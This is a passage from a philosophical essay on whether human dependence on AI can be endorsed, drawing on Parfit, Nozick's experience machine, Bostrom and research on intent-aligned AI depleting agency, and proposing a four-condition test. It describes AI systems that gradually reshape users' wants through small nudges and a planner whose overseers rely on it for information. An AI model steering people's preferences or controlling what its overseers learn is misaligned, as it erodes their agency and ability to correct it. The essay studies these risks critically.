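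Parfit prefers to avoid the conclusion by counting only global desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. You would prefer a life without the addiction, even after taking the morning cravings into account. Ignoring every desire that a person would rather not have would also avoid the conclusion, but it would exclude the desire of someone in agony for the pain to stop, which clearly matters.

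On this view, a chatbot makes its users' lives better if they prefer their lives with it. The number of requests it fulfils is weak evidence of this, especially if the product created many of the desires behind those requests. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because although Parfit's addict regrets his addiction, a willing addict would prefer the life with the drug.

Another of Parfit's examples shows why even that preference isn't decisive. He can spend an evening at a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would not regret either choice. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, then each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. A dependent population might likewise be glad to have AI run its affairs, but it might have been just as glad to run them itself. Parfit suggests comparing how strong each preference would be. If he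 would be very glad to have stayed at home but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, then staying at home is the better choice.

People may also come to prefer a life because they can't have any other. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that people's wants shrink to fit what is available without their noticing. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Buddhist might, and from addiction to a particular thing. Parents in a town with only AI teachers, for example, might say they never wanted a human one. If the town then offered human teachers at the same price and many parents switched, their earlier preference would have been adaptive. If they tried a human teacher and went back to the AI, their preference would be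 much harder to dismiss.

### The experience machine

Many people find the idea of a contented but managed humanity repellent. The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to explain a similar reaction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing, for example, that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants refused in one study and 71 per cent in another.

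But people may refuse for reasons that have little to do with valuing reality. In the first of these studies, about a third of those who refused ignored some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others may have preferred the life they already had, which psychologists call status quo bias.

To test for this bias, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real lives. Only 13 per cent chose it when told they would wake up in a maximum security prison. When told they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent chose it. If people valued reality above everything, far more should have left. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard still thinks that status quo bias and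 a dislike of risk may explain much of the reluctance to plug in. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people already find meaning in simulated experiences.

De Brigard's version has the opposite problem, because staying in the machine is now the status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris. Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his happiest times had been in the machine. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent thought he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. In a separate group of 79 people, 16 per cent would have plugged into Nozick's original machine. Weijers changed several things at once, so status quo bias may not explain the whole difference.

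Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris was also much happier in the machine. Someone could value reality and still think he should give it up for that much extra happiness. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Together, the studies suggest that most people value contact with reality but that many would trade it for enough happiness. Preferences may also vary a lot between groups. Niskanen Center's *Choosing the Experience Machine* describes a class in which all but one student immediately favoured entering the machine for life.

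Status quo bias makes it harder to judge a society dependent on AI, because both our dislike of it and its members' contentment may come partly from attachment to a familiar way of life.

The thought experiment also leaves out collective control. In a 1989 version, Nozick stipulated that friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. A real society that wanted to plug in together would have to find operators it could trust that much. If the operators later turned out to be less friendly, nobody would be outside the machines to replace them.

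### Good lives without suffering or work

Dependence might be worth accepting if it brought enough happiness. Turchin and Denkenberger worry about wireheading, but they mention several philosophers who hope for a safe form of it. One of them, J. Taylor, argues that a cheap and safe version would make people more compassionate and more motivated. She cites experiments in which depressed people stimulated their brains only when they felt depressed. She also quotes the Dalai Lama, who said he would be the first patient if an electrode could safely remove negative emotions without impairing intelligence or the critical mind.

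Such a device could be an enormous good for someone with severe depression. If she used it on bad days and then got on with her life, she would have more control over that life than before. The Dalai Lama's proviso is important, though, because someone with a working critical mind could notice if the device began to harm her and stop using it, whereas the woman who became hooked on her brain electrode couldn't stop.

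In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether people could live well if machines did everything better. Paid work would end, and even shopping, exercise and much of parenting would lose their practical point. He thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, and purposes they chose or took from their traditions. A golfer, for example, would still have to hit the ball herself, because having a robot put it in the hole wouldn't be playing golf.

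Bostrom largely sets aside how humanity would reach his utopia safely. The utopia itself seems compatible with control, since a rich woman who has never worked can still fire her accountant. Anyone who argues that dependence is bad because it makes people idle would have to show what is wrong with Bostrom's golfer. It is easier to defend the claim that dependence is bad when people cannot change their minds.

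### When an AI shapes what people want

Approval counts for less if the system that people approve of also shaped what they want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI could follow people's intentions faithfully and still reduce their agency by changing those intentions. They use "agency" to mean having several worthwhile options in the future and being able to pursue them. People with simple, predictable wants are easier to satisfy, so a system trained to win their approval could end up simplifying what they want, even without lying or seeking power. People might not notice, because feeling in control is an unreliable sign of being in control.

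In one of Mitelut and colleagues' simulations, a person chooses 10,000 times among four options that have the same average reward. Random outside influences change how much she values each one, but she keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the option it estimates is best for her and slightly increases how much she values it. Each increase is 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing one option almost every time. When the AI works only from her original values, she still loses options, but less severely. Strictly limiting how far the AI can shift her values preserves her options.

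The nudges are powerful because they tend to push in the same direction, while random influences mostly cancel out. If each random influence is one unit up or down, 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 units and a million to about 1,000. If each nudge is 0.005 units in favour of the same option, 10,000 of them add up to only 50 units, about half the random total, but a million add up to 5,000, about five times the random total.

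The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the simulated person never gets bored, never notices that her choices are narrowing, and has no friends to suggest something else. Real people do get bored, as participants in the British trial did with warm chatbots. So the simulation shows that obeying people's intentions is not enough to protect their agency, but it cannot show how likely they are to lose it.

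Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to calculate their effect on human agency separately from their other goals. The basic score is

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ),

where f(g) is the value of a goal g to someone's long-term well-being, taking into account whether she can achieve it. Four goals worth 5 each give a score of 20. If an AI makes one of them worth 25 and the other three worthless, the score rises to 25, although she has lost three of her four options. To prevent this, they multiply the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty weight. But zero multiplied by any weight is still zero, so a goal that has disappeared completely adds no penalty, and the score remains 25. It would work better to subtract something for every goal lost.

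They also discuss a version of the endorsement objection, that giving up some abilities for a safer and more predictable life might be a natural step in evolution, as when single cells became parts of larger organisms. In reply, they ask who would be entitled to decide this for everybody, and whether it could ever be safe to hand over nearly all human agency. The safety reply is stronger, because people can approve only of the system they know, and that system may change after they have lost the ability to respond.

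### A test for endorsed delegation

These arguments suggest four conditions for handing decisions to AI without losing control.

1. *People were informed.* They knew what they were handing over, how well the system worked, and who would profit from it.
2. *They would approve on reflection, away from the system's influence.* Their approval does not come only from craving, from a lack of alternatives, or from the AI's own persuasion.
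3. *They can still withdraw.* If they changed their minds, the arrangement would change.
4. *Later generations will be able to choose.* The decision does not bind people who had no part in it.

People's approval of their dependence is more clearly their own if they are informed about it and have reflected on it. They still have control if they can withdraw and if later generations remain free to choose for themselves. A willing addict could approve of the addiction after reflection but would be unable to quit.

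Reflection is the hardest to check. A government could pay a few hundred randomly chosen people to live without the system for six months and then ask whether they wanted it back. Answers in the early weeks might mostly reflect discomfort. Even after six months, families, newspapers, and perhaps campaigners against AI would still influence these people. Nobody can reflect free of all influence, so researchers should compare them with people who kept using the system and people who never used it. Agreement between the groups would be good evidence for the view they shared. If each group preferred its own way of life, the comparison would not show that either was better, and making either one permanent would be reckless.

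People may be unable to live without AI and still control it, as with power grids, if they can change who runs it and what it is used for. The difficulty of giving up AI matters when it is great enough to prevent these changes. A legal right to dismiss an AI is not enough if nobody could exercise that right in practice.

Existing democracies do not fully meet these conditions either. Voters are often badly informed, and they leave debts and laws to people not yet born. It therefore makes more sense to ask how closely an arrangement meets each condition than to require that it meet them all fully.

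### Dismissible planners, contented addicts and their children

The first example is a hypothetical country that uses AI to plan its hospitals and railways. Parliament sets the aims in public and has to renew the system's mandate every five years. Independent auditors compare its plans with a rival system's, and parliament has already replaced the planner once, after a scandal over rural hospitals. The country depends on AI, since no human team could plan nearly as well, but it passes the test. It would begin to fail if parliament learned everything it knew about the planner from the planner itself, because members could still vote to dismiss it but might never find out that they had a reason to.

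In another country, nearly everyone spends most of the day with AI companions and is happy to do so. People know the risks, and most of those who try six months without companions say afterwards that they want them back. But the few who would rather live without them return to them within days. Parliament once voted for a weekly day off from companions, and almost nobody kept to it, including the politicians who had voted for it. This population has lost control over its use of AI, even though most people approve of how they live.

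Whether that is a real loss is harder to decide. These people have lost nothing so far if only pleasure matters, but they have lost something important if governing oneself is valuable in itself. They may think the loss is worth it, and an outsider would find it difficult to prove them wrong about their own lives. But they are also relying on the companions to stay benign, the owners to stay honest, and their own wishes to stay the same. If any of these changed, they could do little about it.

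Their children have an even stronger complaint, because they never had any control, while their parents could say that they had used theirs. The children have had companions since infancy, have never met an adult who lives without one, and learn nothing at school that would help them to do so. They may be as happy as their parents, but their approval is weak evidence because they have nothing to compare their lives with and may reject the alternative only because they can't have it.

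All parents shape what their children want by teaching them a language and often a religion. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off important choices before children are old enough to make them. The Amish, who reject much modern technology, show how hard it can be to judge whether a future is open. Many Amish teenagers see something of the outside world before they decide whether to be baptised, and most join the church. But their schooling usually ends at about 14, which makes it harder to leave.

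The children of the contented population have fewer options than Amish teenagers, who can see another way of life nearby. If these children raise their own children the same way, the loss of control could last for many generations without anyone choosing it again. Keeping some towns, schools and workplaces that function without AI companions would give young people somewhere else to go, if they could visit before deciding and afford to stay.
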